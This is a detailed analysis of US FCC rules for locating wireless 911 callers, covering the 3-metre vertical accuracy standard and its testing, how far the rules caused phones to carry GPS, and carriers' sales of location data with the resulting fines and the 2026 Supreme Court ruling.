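In August 2018 the carriers proposed that 80 percent of height estimates be within 5 metres of the phone's actual height, according to NPSTC's *FCC Urged to Adopt Indoor 911 Z-Axis Accuracy Standard*. The requirement would apply only to phones that could estimate height with a barometric sensor. Both vendors in Stage Z had met that limit. Public safety agencies preferred 2 metres, which would more accurately place a caller on a specific floor, according to RCR Wireless' *What is Z-axis location information for wireless 911 calls?*

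If floors are 3 metres apart, an error of 5 metres can place the caller two floors too high or too low, so responders may have to search five floors. With an error of 3 metres, they may have to search three. Even an error of 2 metres can place the caller one floor off, because the nearest floor is certain to be correct only if the error is less than 1.5 metres.

The FCC proposed a height accuracy limit of 3 metres in early 2019 and adopted it that November. This was a reasonable choice on the evidence, since NextNav had already achieved much better accuracy and Polaris said it could meet the limit with proper calibration. But neither company had shown that its system would work on millions of phones, and the official report had not settled whether it would.

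### Which phones have to report height

As the FCC restated it in 2020, the limit applies to 80 percent of calls from "z-axis capable devices". A phone is capable if it already has the sensor and any other hardware it needs to measure and report height, even if it needs new software.

Under this definition, carriers don't have to persuade customers to replace their phones, as they did under the 95 percent requirement. But the definition leaves out callers whose phones aren't capable. If 70 percent of a carrier's 911 calls come from capable phones and 80 percent of those meet the limit, the carrier complies even though only 56 percent of its 911 calls have a height accurate to 3 metres. The FCC set no quota for phones with barometric sensors, so the share of calls from capable phones grows only as fast as manufacturers choose to include the sensors and customers buy new phones.

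The 2015 rules required vertical location technology to cover 80 percent of the population in each large market. That suited systems built city by city, such as networks of beacons or pressure stations. In a July 2020 order, the FCC let nationwide carriers meet the 2021 and 2023 deadlines instead with technology in the phone, as long as customers could use it throughout the carrier's network. The order also extended the vertical location requirement to the whole country, with a deadline of April 2025 for nationwide carriers and April 2026 for smaller ones.

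The new option favoured software that came with the phone's operating system, because it could reach customers in small towns as easily as those in the 25 largest markets without local equipment.

### Apple and Google

Apple introduced Hybridized Emergency Location (HELO) in 2015, and Google offers Emergency Location Service (ELS) on most Android phones. Both combine satellite signals with information from Wi-Fi access points and the phone's sensors. This approach replaced A-GPS as the main method. Carriers used it for 17 percent of wireless 911 calls in 2017 and 80 percent in 2022, according to FCC figures based on combined reports from the three nationwide carriers.

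The location rules don't bind Apple or Google. But to comply with the height rule, carriers came to depend on the two companies as suppliers, as they had depended on phone and chip makers 20 years earlier. In 2001 a carrier could choose among several handset manufacturers, but almost every smartphone now runs on software from Apple or Google.

The second round of tests, Stage Za, ran from September 2019 to February 2020 and included Google's service. Hill reports that more than half of the calls were located to within 3 metres, and that Google reached the required 80 percent in only one of the four kinds of area. Google persuaded the FCC to keep the detailed results confidential.

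T-Mobile estimated that Google's and Apple's services together would locate about 55 percent of its calls to within 3 metres. NextNav, which competes with both, published the estimate and noted that it was speculative. T-Mobile had assumed a 50 percent success rate for iPhones, which nobody had yet tested in the test bed. Even so, the evidence showed that the carriers' preferred technology was not ready.

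### The missed deadline of April 2021

AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon asked the FCC to relax the 3-metre limit or the deadlines, but the FCC refused in July 2020. CTIA then asked for more time, arguing that the pandemic had closed the buildings the testers needed. Seven public safety organisations opposed the request, according to Inside Towers' *Public Safety Groups Oppose CTIA's Request for More Time on Vertical E911*. In November 2020 Apple's lawyer told the FCC that its height estimates might not be ready for outside testing before the end of March 2021, a few days before the deadline.

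The FCC rejected CTIA's petition in January 2021. The three carriers asked for waivers the next month, and the deadline passed on 3 April without proof that they had met it. After an investigation, the FCC announced consent decrees with all three on 3 June 2021. Each carrier paid $100,000 and promised to start sending its available height information nationwide within seven days. Each also had to run specific tests and report on its progress towards supplying addresses and floor levels. In return, the FCC gave the carriers until 3 April 2022 to meet the 3-metre limit.

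The payments were no larger than those in the first settlements of 2002. The promise to send data mattered more, because call centres across the country began to receive heights almost four years before the nationwide deadline. However, nobody had shown that those heights were accurate enough to identify a floor.

A fourth carrier, DISH, paid the same amount in November 2024. It admitted launching voice service without vertical location in two of the 25 largest markets in January 2023, and then in others.

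Testing resumed in December 2021 with Stage Zb, which covered both Apple's and Google's services and ended in May 2022. On 2 June the three carriers certified that they had complied as of 3 April. CTIA reported that the two services together had located at least 80 percent of calls to within 3 metres.

| Test | Technology | Vertical result |
|---|---|---|
| CSRIC, 2012 | Barometric sensors with local calibration | 67 percent within 2.9 metres |
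| Stage Z, 2018 | NextNav | 80 percent within 1.8 metres |
| Stage Z, 2018 | Polaris, without background calibration | 80 percent within 4.8 metres |
| Stage Za, 2019–20 | Google's ELS | More than half within 3 metres |
| Stage Zb, 2021–22 | Google's ELS and Apple's HELO, combined | At least 80 percent within 3 metres |

The last result is hard to judge because the FCC received the reports under a request for confidentiality. The result also combines two services, so one of them could have failed on its own. For example, if they handled equal numbers of calls, success rates of 74 and 88 percent would average 81 percent.

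### How test results become proof of compliance

A carrier cannot measure its accuracy on real emergency calls, because nobody records exactly where each caller was. The FCC's method therefore combines test results with data from live calls. The test bed measures how often each technology meets the limit in each of the four kinds of area. Every quarter, carriers report data on live 911 calls from six cities and their surroundings, including which technology located the callers and in what kind of area.

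A carrier that uses a technology on its network in the same way as in the tests may rely on the test results to be presumed compliant. A call centre that finds the location data poor can complain to the carrier, and may ask the FCC to enforce the rules if the carrier does not resolve the problem within 90 days. Before asking the FCC, the call centre must have policies for obtaining all the location data that carriers make available.

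To certify their compliance in 2022, the carriers weighted the test results by the share of live calls from each kind of area. These hypothetical figures show the effect:

| Area | Share of calls | Test calls within 3 metres | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense urban | 5 percent | 60 percent | 3.0 |
| Urban | 15 percent | 70 percent | 10.5 |
| Suburban | 60 percent | 85 percent | 51.0 |
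| Rural | 20 percent | 90 percent | 18.0 |
| All areas | 100 percent | | 82.5 percent |

The technology passes even though it misses the 80 percent requirement in both areas where most tall buildings stand. The FCC's 2000 guidelines allowed weighting by calls, and there was a case for doing this with horizontal accuracy. Such weighting makes much less sense for height, because a caller in a single-storey house gains almost nothing from an accurate height measurement.

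Outsiders have little opportunity to check the results. The indoor rules rely on carriers' certifications and do not require carriers to submit test data, as the FCC noted in May 2026. APCO and NENA sit on a committee that advises the test bed, but strict confidentiality agreements limit how they can use the information they receive. Confidentiality encourages companies such as Apple and Google to take part, which the FCC's location rules do not require. But it also prevents a fire chief in Chicago, for example, from finding out how well either company's location service works in a high-rise.

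### What the FCC proposed in March 2025

On 27 March 2025, a week before the nationwide deadline, the FCC's commissioners voted 4–0 to propose stricter rules. The FCC wrote that the heights call centres received were often too imprecise to act on or came in a format that was hard to use.

Under the FCC's 2019 order, carriers report a caller's height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface that satellite systems use. This differs from height above the street or sea level. On the New York waterfront, the ground is about 30 metres below the ellipsoid, so a caller 25 metres above the street appears at roughly minus 5 metres. One commissioner objected in a statement that such figures offer "remarkably little" to an operator with seconds to act.

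The FCC proposed that carriers also send the height above ground, which is the reported height minus the height of the terrain at the caller's horizontal position. In the New York example, a reported height of −5 metres minus a terrain height of −30 metres gives 25 metres above ground. The US Geological Survey publishes free terrain data for the whole country on a grid of about 10 metres. Nationwide carriers would have 12 months to comply, and smaller ones would have 24.

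The calculation is simple, but it adds a source of error because it depends on the horizontal position. If a street rises by 10 metres in every 100 and the reported position is 40 metres too far uphill, the terrain height is 4 metres too high and the caller appears more than a floor too low. In Stage Z, about a third of the calls in dense urban areas had horizontal errors larger than 40 metres. CTIA raised the question of conversion errors before the vote, according to Communications Daily's *CTIA Suggests Numerous Changes to Location Accuracy FNPRM* (2025), and the FCC included it in the final notice.

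The agency asked whether it should require a floor number in every case, but did not propose to do so. Dividing the height by 3 metres to estimate the floor would be simple but unreliable, because lobbies, offices and flats have different ceiling heights. Digital building maps would give more reliable floor numbers where they exist. The companies RapidSOS and GeoComm already convert some callers' positions into floors for call centres that use their service.

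The FCC also proposed to change the testing:

- A technology would have to meet the 3-metre limit in each of the four kinds of area, without averaging.
- APCO, NENA, the state 911 administrators' group NASNA and smaller carriers could obtain the detailed test data free of charge within 30 days, under confidentiality terms.
- The three public safety groups could challenge a technology's approval until 60 days after a carrier certified its compliance.
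- Nationwide carriers would have 24 months to deploy dispatchable location or a technology that passed under the new rules.

The notice asked how to increase the number of calls with a dispatchable location, and whether to abolish the original Phase II rules. Communications Daily's *Public Safety FNPRMs Saw Changes of Note Before Commissioner Approval* (2025) reported that the final version also asked what role device manufacturers and cable companies should play. APCO had urged the FCC to examine what manufacturers and operating-system developers could contribute. Imposing location requirements on them would break with the FCC's practice since 1996.

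### The responses, and where the proposals stand

Carriers opposed most of the changes, according to Communications Daily's *Carriers Question Need for Revised Wireless Location Accuracy Rules* (2025). T-Mobile argued that new rules would conflict with the administration's aim of reducing regulation. CTIA wanted more testing and said nobody had brought the test bed a workable way to increase the number of addresses. The Competitive Carriers Association said call centres and their suppliers were better placed to convert heights, and reported "near-universal opposition" to testing each kind of area separately.

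NASNA supported separate testing, arguing that a single 80 percent requirement lets carriers succeed in some areas and fail in others. The critics had the weaker case on this point. If the technology already works in dense cities, the change would require little of carriers beyond some retesting. If it doesn't, it is still certified under the existing rule for the buildings that prompted the height requirement.

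The dispute over height above ground is more evenly balanced. APCO told the FCC that few call centres have the resources even to explore how to use height above the ellipsoid, and NASNA agreed that many cannot convert it. Privacy groups including EPIC (2025) also supported sending both heights, but noted that this would mean more data.

NENA, however, sided with the carriers. The FCC had relied on a 2020 filing in which NENA called it reasonable to make carriers sponsor a basic conversion service. By July 2025, NENA argued that a carrier's conversion would be less useful than one based on local data, and that the necessary standards would take years. In its 2022 guidelines, NENA had already advised against passing converted heights on to others.

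NENA is probably right about accuracy where a call centre has good local maps. But the FCC's proposal would keep the original height figure, so those centres could still convert it themselves, and the others would receive a converted figure they could use. Dispatchers might trust a poor conversion, so the uncertainty figure that accompanies it is important.

The proposals still appear to be pending in late 2026. APCO's *Public Filings*, which lists the association's submissions and major FCC decisions, had no entry on location accuracy later than June 2025 in a copy archived in May 2026. That month the FCC issued a narrower order in the same proceeding, allowing T-Mobile to locate 911 callers with Europe's Galileo satellites as well as GPS, as AT&T had been able to do since 2020. In T-Mobile's laboratory tests, the combination was at least as accurate as GPS alone. To guard against interference,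 T-Mobile plans to require manufacturers to make phones that can switch Galileo off.

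## How far the rules caused phones to carry location hardware

The FCC's location rules never required phones to contain GPS receivers, although almost every smartphone now has one. Phones would have gained GPS eventually without the rules, because manufacturers also built it into models for countries without such rules. More plausibly, the rules brought GPS into phones years before customers would have paid for it. Comparing American carriers partly tests this claim, because some met the rules with GPS phones and others with network equipment.

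### How many phones had GPS

The best American figures come from carriers that had to count their location-capable phones for the FCC. Those that asked for more time to meet the 95 percent requirement reported that between 74 and 92 percent of their phones were location-capable at the end of 2005. Carriers that located callers from the network did not have to count GPS phones at that time.

Market research firms mostly counted phones shipped worldwide. In the table, WCDMA is the 3G successor to GSM.

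| Year | Phones counted | With GPS | Research firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | All | 109.6 million (11.1 percent) | iSuppli |
| 2007 | All | About 140 million | ABI Research |
| 2007 | All | 175 million | Berg Insight |
| 2008 | GSM and WCDMA | 78 million (under 8 percent) | Berg Insight |
| 2009 | GSM and WCDMA | 150 million (15 percent) | Berg Insight |
| 2010 | GSM and WCDMA | 295 million | Berg Insight |

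The 2006 figure comes from Circuits Assembly's *GPS-Enabled Mobile Handset Shipments to More Than Quadruple by 2011*. The two estimates for 2007 come from Microwave Journal's *Wholesale prices of GPS-enabled handsets to fall under $200 by 2010* and MundoGEO's *Berg Insight says GPS-enabled handset shipments will reach 560 million in 2012* (2008). The blog pctelecoms (2010) reported the figures for 2008 and 2009. The 2010 figure is from Mobile Europe's *Shipments of GPS-enabled GSM/WCDMA handsets grew 97 percent in 2010, says report*.

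Most of the early GPS phones used CDMA. Shipments of GPS phones using GSM or WCDMA rose almost 200 percent in 2008, to Berg's figure of 78 million, according to Comms Business' *Shipments of GPS-enabled GSM and WCDMA handsets up almost 200%*. That implies about 26 million in 2007. The remaining 85 percent or so of Berg's 2007 total used other standards, mainly CDMA.

Berg's figures conflict with the FCC's 2011 statement that almost all 2G and 3G phones shipped in 2010 had GPS chips. If 150 million phones were 15 percent of the GSM and WCDMA market in 2009, that market was about 1 billion phones. Unless the market shrank, less than 30 percent of its phones had GPS in 2010. The FCC may have relied on a misreading of Berg's report. Fierce Network's *GPS-enabled handset shipments rocketed by 100% in 2010* misreported Berg's growth of almost 97 percent as "nearly 100 per cent" of the phones shipped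 having GPS. The American share was probably higher than the world's because so many American phones used CDMA, but that difference alone would not bring the share close to 100 percent.

A later iSuppli estimate is also hard to accept. According to the trade magazine TWICE, iSuppli estimated that 187.8 million phones with GPS shipped in the first quarter of 2009, or 56.1 percent of all phones. At that rate, manufacturers would have shipped 500 million in eight months. But late that year, *The Smartphone Revolution*, by the GPS engineer Frank van Diggelen, said that at least 300 million phones had GPS in total, and that credible estimates ranged above 500 million. Berg's lower counts fit these totals better.

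### What the hardware cost

Van Diggelen said in 2009 that the parts needed to add GPS to a phone cost "just a few dollars". He worked for Broadcom, which sold GPS chips, so he had an interest in giving a low figure. His figure also came eight years after Sprint's first GPS phone, and it leaves out the cost of testing phones and of the servers that carriers needed for assisted GPS.

The price fell partly because receivers became more sensitive. Van Diggelen estimates that sensitivity improved almost a thousandfold in about a decade. Engineers had expected this mainly to make GPS work indoors, but it also let manufacturers use very cheap antennas.

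Another improvement made GPS practical in GSM phones. GPS receivers use circuits called correlators to compare a satellite's code with their own copy. Before 1999, receivers had only two or three correlators for each satellite they tracked, so they had to try one alignment after another unless precise time narrowed the search. The time on GSM networks could be wrong by as much as two seconds. The start-up Global Locate, where van Diggelen had worked, then built a chip with tens of thousands of correlators, which could try every alignment at once. With this chip, a GSM phone could search nearly as well as a CDMA phone. The first smartphone with this kind of chip, a version of HP's iPaq, appeared in 2005.

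In the same year, the first GPS receiver on a single piece of silicon went on sale. Earlier receivers had typically packed together separate pieces for the processor, the radio tuner and the memory. The new one put the tuner and the signal-processing circuits on one chip and ran the GPS software on the phone's own processor. By 2009, sales had passed 50 million units.

GPS spread to GSM smartphones soon afterwards. Van Diggelen counted no models with GPS in 1999, fewer than ten in 2004 and 228 in 2009. The timing suggests that cheaper and better chips caused the increase, since the FCC's main rules for GSM carriers did not change between 2004 and 2007.

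The rules may also have helped pay for the development of GPS chips for phones. Van Diggelen calls the American 911 requirement the "catalyst" for GPS in phones, first on CDMA and iDEN networks and later worldwide. He points out that Qualcomm bought SnapTrack for $1 billion in 2000, months after the FCC had opened its rules to handset-based solutions, and that many start-ups followed. Qualcomm may also have expected to profit from navigation and other commercial services, so the rules alone may not explain the price, but the purchase shows that a large company was willing to invest heavily before GPS phones had a proven market.

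### CDMA and GSM carriers under the same rules

RCR Wireless reported in 2007 that CDMA carriers had generally chosen GPS phones, while GSM carriers had chosen network-based solutions. By then, most phones on the large CDMA networks had GPS.

This comparison shows that the rules alone did not put GPS into phones. Phase II applied equally to both groups, but only one bought GPS phones in large numbers. Much of the difference was technical, because CDMA networks had precise time and Qualcomm's chipsets included GPS.

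CDMA carriers chose GPS partly for its accuracy, not only because it came with the chipset. Verizon and Qwest, which both used CDMA, switched their plans to assisted GPS in 2001 because they worried about the accuracy of network-based systems, according to Urgent Communications' *E911*. Without an accuracy standard, they would have had much less reason to switch.

Qualcomm's chipsets can't explain why Motorola phones on Nextel's iDEN network gained GPS. Under its FCC waiver, Nextel had committed to dates for introducing these phones, which supports the view that the rules mattered. However, iDEN also had precise time, which helps phones use GPS, and Nextel's many business customers may have wanted to track their workers and vehicles.

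The rules also discouraged some carriers from using GPS. Urgent Communications reported that T-Mobile gave the 95 percent penetration requirement as one reason for choosing a network-based solution. That approach put the location equipment at cell sites, so customers could keep their old phones. The requirement increased the number of GPS phones in use at carriers that had chosen GPS, but made GPS less attractive to carriers that had not yet decided.

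### When American GSM phones gained GPS

AT&T added assisted GPS to its GSM network in September 2008. Converge Digest's *AT&T Deploys A-GPS to Bolster Location Based Services* (2008) describes an announcement about navigation and does not mention 911. The network would help phones find the user's initial position in under 20 seconds instead of up to several minutes. AT&T planned to launch two applications with spoken directions in the following weeks.

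Regulation may still have influenced the decision. Two weeks earlier, AT&T had proposed its version of the county standard with APCO and NENA, expecting that network-based carriers might need GPS phones to meet it. Assisted GPS would serve both navigation and 911, so it is impossible to tell from the date of the investment which purpose mattered more.

T-Mobile and the Rural Cellular Association gave a third explanation in 2008, telling the FCC that GSM carriers' use of assisted GPS was "directly tied" to their introduction of 3G service. T-Mobile was behind AT&T in building its 3G network and wanted most of the proposed deadlines extended by at least two years. The association's members had not yet started deploying 3G or phones with assisted GPS. The largest carriers also had exclusive deals with manufacturers for some phones, which limited the models that small carriers could buy.

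*A Perspective on GPS/GNSS in Consumer Segment*, by Qualcomm's Cormac Conroy (2010), includes a timeline that similarly describes AT&T and T-Mobile as moving to assisted GPS for 911 on phones that worked with both 2G and 3G. This supports the companies' account that their customers got GPS when they bought a 3G phone, and that the carriers then used it to locate 911 calls.

The county standard of 2010 may have sped up the last part of the change. Corr Wireless had asked the FCC to make manufacturers sell all their phones to small carriers on equal terms, so that these carriers could get models with assisted GPS. T-Mobile replied that this was unnecessary because the proposed deadlines would already lead carriers to include the technology. But T-Mobile was arguing against another requirement, and the effect it predicted was probably small. The FCC estimated that 85 percent of mobile users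 would have GPS phones by 2018 even without new rules, according to Fierce Network's *FCC mandates stricter phone location requirements for E911*. The county standard would have mattered mainly for cheap phones, whose buyers were slower to move to 3G.

### Phones in Europe and Asia

European carriers had no comparable accuracy rule when GPS reached their customers' phones. Comms Business' *60% of phones to have GPS by 2010* described the European Union's plans for locating emergency callers as vague and said some member states had not introduced the common emergency number, 112. Berg analyst André Malm expected new rules only once Europe's Galileo satellites were working, around 2010.

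GSM phones with GPS sold in Europe anyway. MundoGEO reported that Malm dated the breakthrough outside the CDMA market to 2007 and credited the Finnish company Nokia and others. According to Circuits Assembly, a Nokia smartphone with GPS was the best-selling model on the website of O2, a European carrier, in September 2007. GPS therefore became common in GSM phones in Europe at about the same time as in the United States, or slightly earlier. This is the best evidence that the American rules did little directly to bring GPS to GSM phones.

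The comparison with Europe can't rule out an indirect effect. Nokia sold phones worldwide and could use chips from companies that had first aimed at the American 911 market. If the rules made those chips available sooner, they also brought GPS to European phones sooner, and the comparison underestimates the rules' effect.

Japan had a rule, but it took effect only in April 2007, more than five years after KDDI, a Japanese CDMA carrier, began selling GPS phones with navigation services. iSuppli expected South Korea, where CDMA was dominant, to be among the countries where GPS phones were most common. Both cases suggest that CDMA carriers could find a commercial use for GPS without a legal duty. They are weaker evidence that American carriers would have acted equally early, because KDDI used Qualcomm's location technology, which Qualcomm was developing while it pressed the FCC to keep to its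 schedule for GPS phones.

### Whether demand would have been enough

Customers' behaviour in the United States supports the case that the rules caused phones to carry location hardware. In 2008, 16.9 million people, or 7.5 percent of mobile subscribers, used maps on their phones, according to Comscore's *As families hit the road this summer, more will be turning to* (2008). Of these, 73 percent used a web browser, and less than a third used a downloaded application. ABI Research estimated in TWICE that only about 9.5 million people in North America paid for GPS services on their phones in 2009. Yet tens of millions of Americans had GPS phones by the end of 2005, and carriers had put the hardware in most of their customers' phones years before most of those customers used it.

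Carriers may have seen commercial value in GPS despite low use. Circuits Assembly attributed the growth in GPS phones to both the 911 requirement and the carriers' plans for paid location services. In August 2007 Qualcomm said that most of the location services offered by more than 50 major operators worldwide used its technology. Comms Business reported that Malm thought the industry had a "strategic interest" in creating a base for such services. A carrier might therefore have bought GPS phones before customers asked for them, hoping to sell a service later.

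Demand also grew quickly once the phones and applications improved. The number of American map users rose by 82 percent in the year before Comscore's 2008 report. Comscore's *Mobile Mapping and Direction Services Post Strong Increases Across Europe* reported a 68 percent rise in five large European countries, from 12.5 million to 21.1 million users, in the year to February 2010. ABI expected the iPhone to be the main reason for further growth in paid navigation. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth were also becoming more common in smartphones during this period, although no location rule encouraged carriers to include them.

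The argument that commercial demand put location hardware in phones is strongest for GSM models after 2007, but the rules are the more likely cause for CDMA and iDEN models between 2001 and 2006. The large manufacturers were waiting for firm orders, and the quotas gave carriers a reason to place them. Sprint subsidised its GPS phones. Commercial services might have persuaded some carriers to offer a few expensive GPS models, but they gave carriers little reason to include GPS in every new phone, including the cheapest.

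About six years passed between Sprint's first GPS phone in 2001 and the breakthrough outside the CDMA market in 2007, but that gap is not a reliable measure of how much time the rules saved. It is too long because CDMA phones would probably have had GPS before GSM phones without any rule, since CDMA networks had precise time. It may also be too short, because GSM phones might have had to wait beyond 2007 if the American rules had not encouraged companies to develop better chips.

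The available figures are not enough to estimate the size of either error. A CDMA country that had neither an emergency rule nor access to Qualcomm's GPS chipsets would be a better comparison, but Qualcomm sold its chipsets worldwide. It is reasonable to conclude that the rules made GPS standard in American CDMA and iDEN phones several years early, and may have brought it to GSM phones somewhat sooner by creating an early market for the chips.

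### Whether call centres could use the positions

In October 2003, two years after Phase II began, only 18 percent of call centres received Phase II data from at least one carrier, while nearly 65 percent received Phase I data. These figures come from *Uneven Implementation of Wireless Enhanced 911 Raises Prospect of Piecemeal Availability* (2003) by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. By January 2006, the shares had risen to 57 percent for Phase II and nearly 80 percent for Phase I, according to GAO's *States' Collection and Use of Funds for Wireless Enhanced 911 Services* (2006).

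Even the 57 percent of call centres with Phase II might not have received callers' positions from every carrier in their areas. At the end of 2005, 81 percent of Sprint Nextel's customers had location-capable phones. If its customers had called equally often from every call centre's area, and every centre with Phase II could have used Sprint Nextel's data, only about 46 percent of their calls would have been made on a location-capable phone to a centre that could receive its position. The true share could be higher, because large call centres may have been ready sooner, or lower, because some centres received data only from other carriers.

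By 2003 the technology for locating phones was no longer the main obstacle. GAO found that a lack of state or local funding delayed Phase II most, followed by poor coordination. To use a phone's latitude and longitude, a call centre usually had to buy mapping software and often new computers. GAO estimated the total cost to carriers, states and localities at more than $8 billion over five years, and the federal government had provided nothing towards the local share.

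By 2006 almost every state charged mobile subscribers for 911 improvements. Monthly fees ranged from 20 cents to $3 among the states that answered GAO's survey. Four states reported that they had not spent all the money on 911 in 2005, and one of them had used some of it to balance its budget. Congress had authorised $250 million a year in matching grants from 2005 to 2009, but appropriated none of it in the first year.

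GAO also asked state officials when Phase II would work throughout their states with at least one carrier. Of the 44 who replied, ten said it already did and 21 expected it within five years. Three expected it to take longer, five said it might never happen, and five could not judge. The FCC could fine a carrier for selling too few location-capable phones, but it had no authority to set deadlines for call centres.

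Even call centres that were ready to receive location data did not get a position with every call. In 2014 the FCC discussed data indicating that the percentage of wireless 911 calls that delivered Phase II positions had fallen significantly, although far more people had GPS phones by then. The FCC's 2015 order requires carriers to tell a call centre, on request, what percentage of its wireless calls included a Phase II position. This percentage is a better measure of what dispatchers receive than the share of phones with GPS, but it does not show whether the positions were correct.

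### Evidence on response times and deaths

The FCC has relied on medical research to estimate the benefits of locating callers more accurately. In 2011 it cited a finding that reaching a cardiac arrest patient three minutes sooner improves the chance of survival "almost four-fold". The finding supports faster responses, but it does not show how often an accurate position saves three minutes. Many callers can give their address, and in other cases the ambulance's distance from the patient causes most of the delay.

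For its indoor rules, the FCC estimated that more accurate positions could save about 10,000 lives a year. It used a study of ambulance calls in the Salt Lake City area that linked one-minute-faster responses to fewer deaths, and assumed its rules would save about a minute on a large number of calls. The study measured the effect of faster ambulances, not of more accurate positions, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If more accurate positions saved an average of 15 seconds on those calls, and the number of lives saved fell in proportion, the estimate would drop to about 2,500.

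The uneven spread of Phase II would allow a more direct test. Well over a third of the country's call centres began receiving Phase II positions at different times between October 2003 and January 2006. Researchers could compare the change in response times and deaths after each centre's switch with the change in similar areas that were still waiting. They would need to separate wireless calls from landline calls and account for other improvements each centre made when it bought the new equipment.

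## Other uses of the location data

Much of the equipment that carriers installed to meet the FCC's 911 rules could also locate people who were not calling 911. A separate law, section 222 of the Communications Act, which Congress extended to cover location in 1999, governs what carriers may do with location data. In 2024 the FCC fined the national carriers nearly $200 million under that section for failing to protect location data they had sold.

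### Section 222 and the consent rule

Congress added section 222 in February 1996, four months before the FCC adopted its first wireless location rule. The section protects customer proprietary network information (CPNI), which includes the numbers a customer calls and how much they use the service. A carrier may use or disclose an identifiable customer's information only to provide the service, unless the customer approves or the law requires it. Carriers may also use or disclose it for purposes such as billing and preventing fraud.

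The 911 Act of October 1999 added the word "location" to the definition, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Privacy of customer information*. It also let carriers disclose a mobile user's "call location information" without consent in these cases:

- to call centres, ambulance and fire services, police and hospitals, so that they can respond to the user's call for help
- to the user's legal guardian or immediate family, in an emergency that involves a risk of death or serious physical harm
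- to database companies, solely to help deliver emergency services

A carrier must get the customer's "express prior authorization" for almost any other use of the location data, so it cannot treat silence as consent. The emergency exception lets police receive a 911 caller's location, but it doesn't let them look up a suspect who hasn't called.

Carriers may use aggregate data without consent once they have removed customers' identities, for example to measure traffic on a highway. The section applies only to telecommunications companies, so it does not cover an app that reads the phone's GPS position directly.

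The wording of section 222 has caused a dispute about whether it protects locations recorded between calls. The definition refers to the location of a "telecommunications service", and the consent clause to "call location information", but a phone reports to nearby cell sites whenever it is on. In a brief supporting the FCC against Verizon, EPIC (2025) and four other groups argued that the section covers mobile location data under both its text and its purpose. They have the better argument about its purpose, because if the protection applied only during calls, a carrier could sell a record of a customer's movements for the whole day, minus the time spent on calls.

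### Free 911 service in return for the data

In 2000, Cell-Loc and U.S. Wireless hoped that revenue from commercial services would pay for locating 911 callers. The FCC reported that U.S. Wireless planned to raise this money by using other location information from the phones of carriers' customers.

Both systems located phones from the network, so they could also locate phones whose owners had never asked for a location service. By then, section 222 required those owners' consent for commercial uses. Funding for the free 911 service therefore depended on how many customers agreed, which nobody knew. Funding a safety service through commercial uses of location data also gives the supplier a reason to collect positions all day, although 911 needs them only during emergency calls.

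### How the carriers sold locations

The carriers later built their own businesses selling location data. Until 2019, AT&T and Verizon sold their customers' locations through intermediaries to companies that offered services such as roadside assistance, according to the Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). T-Mobile and Sprint had similar programmes. The carriers sold the data to aggregators, which shared them with the companies that served the customer, according to PhoneArena's *Court rules that the FCC lawfully fined T-Mobile*.

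This arrangement put two companies between the carrier and the person who was supposed to have consented. In 2018, news reports revealed misuse of a service that one of the buyers, Securus, ran to let law enforcement officers find phones. Officers were supposed to upload a warrant or other legal authority for each search, but a Missouri sheriff reportedly obtained locations after uploading "utterly irrelevant materials". The sheriff was not answering calls for help, so the emergency exception would not have covered the searches.

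T-Mobile and Sprint did not deny that companies with access to the data had failed to get customers' consent. They also kept selling locations for some time without new safeguards, according to the appeals court ruling reported in Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile, Sprint Can’t Shake $92 Million Location Data Fine* (2025).

The Supreme Court's opinion does not make clear whether buyers received positions as accurate as those that 911 call centres receive. Chief Justice John Roberts described only the signals, or pings, that phones exchange with cell sites. He also wrote that roadside assistance needs accurate locations. A location based only on a rural cell site can leave a tow truck driver with many square kilometres to search. Some buyers therefore probably wanted more precise locations, and because of Phase II, the carriers had systems that could supply them. Section 222 requires consent for both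 rough and precise locations, so the FCC could find a violation without resolving the question.

### The fines of 2024

The FCC proposed fines in 2020 and made them final on 29 April 2024. It faulted the carriers for not taking reasonable steps to keep the data confidential, such as checking the buyers properly. Selling location data with the customer's consent remained legal.

| Carrier | Fine | Appeals court | Status |
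|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | $57.3 million | Fifth Circuit cancelled the fine | Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2026; AT&T seeks a refund |
| Verizon | $46.9 million | Second Circuit upheld the fine | Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 and refused a rehearing in August |
| T-Mobile | $80 million | D.C. Circuit upheld the fine | Petition to the Supreme Court |
| Sprint, now part of T-Mobile | $12 million | D.C. Circuit upheld the fine | Same petition |

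The fines for selling location data were far larger than those for failing to locate callers. AT&T's was about 26 times the $2.2 million that the FCC had proposed in 2002 for the company's 911 violations, without adjusting for inflation. But the FCC imposed the fines for data sales about six years after the first news reports, and the carriers said they had stopped the sales by 2019.

### Whether the FCC needs a jury

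The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in civil suits over more than $20. The FCC decides whether to fine a carrier without a jury, after sending it a notice that describes the suspected violation and reading its written reply. In 2024 the Supreme Court barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing civil penalties through its in-house process, and the carriers argued that the same reasoning applied to the FCC's fines.

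The Fifth Circuit agreed with AT&T. The law provides for a jury trial if the government sues to collect an unpaid fine, but the court thought that trial would come too late. By then, the FCC would already have found the facts and decided on guilt and punishment, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* explains. The Second and D.C. Circuits held that the later trial was enough.

On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the FCC, 8–1. Roberts reasoned that an FCC fine does not oblige a carrier to pay. The agency cannot seize the carrier's assets, charge interest, or hold an unpaid fine against the carrier in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury, which gives the FCC's findings no weight. The carriers therefore kept their right to a jury until they chose to pay.

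Justice Clarence Thomas accepted this reading of the law for future cases but dissented because the FCC had told the carriers otherwise. The agency wrote in its orders that payment "shall be made" within 30 days and that it did not need a court to impose penalties. The carriers paid under protest because they understood that an appeals court would not review their fines until they did. At that time, no carrier had ever received a jury trial in a collection suit, and several courts had limited what a company could dispute in one. Thomas had the stronger case on fairness to AT&T and Verizon, because a company that reads such an order is unlikely to think payment is voluntary.

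The majority left open whether the orders had misled the carriers into paying and whether the carriers could get their money back. All three companies then sought refunds (Broadband Breakfast, *AT&T Seeking Refund on FCC Location Data Fine*, 2026). Verizon's attempt failed first, when the Supreme Court refused to reconsider its case (Betz, *Supreme Court rejects Verizon effort to get $46.9M FCC fine refund*, 2026). In September the FCC opposed AT&T's request and defended the fine, although its chairman, Brendan Carr, had opposed that fine as a commissioner (Neenan, *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T*, 2026).

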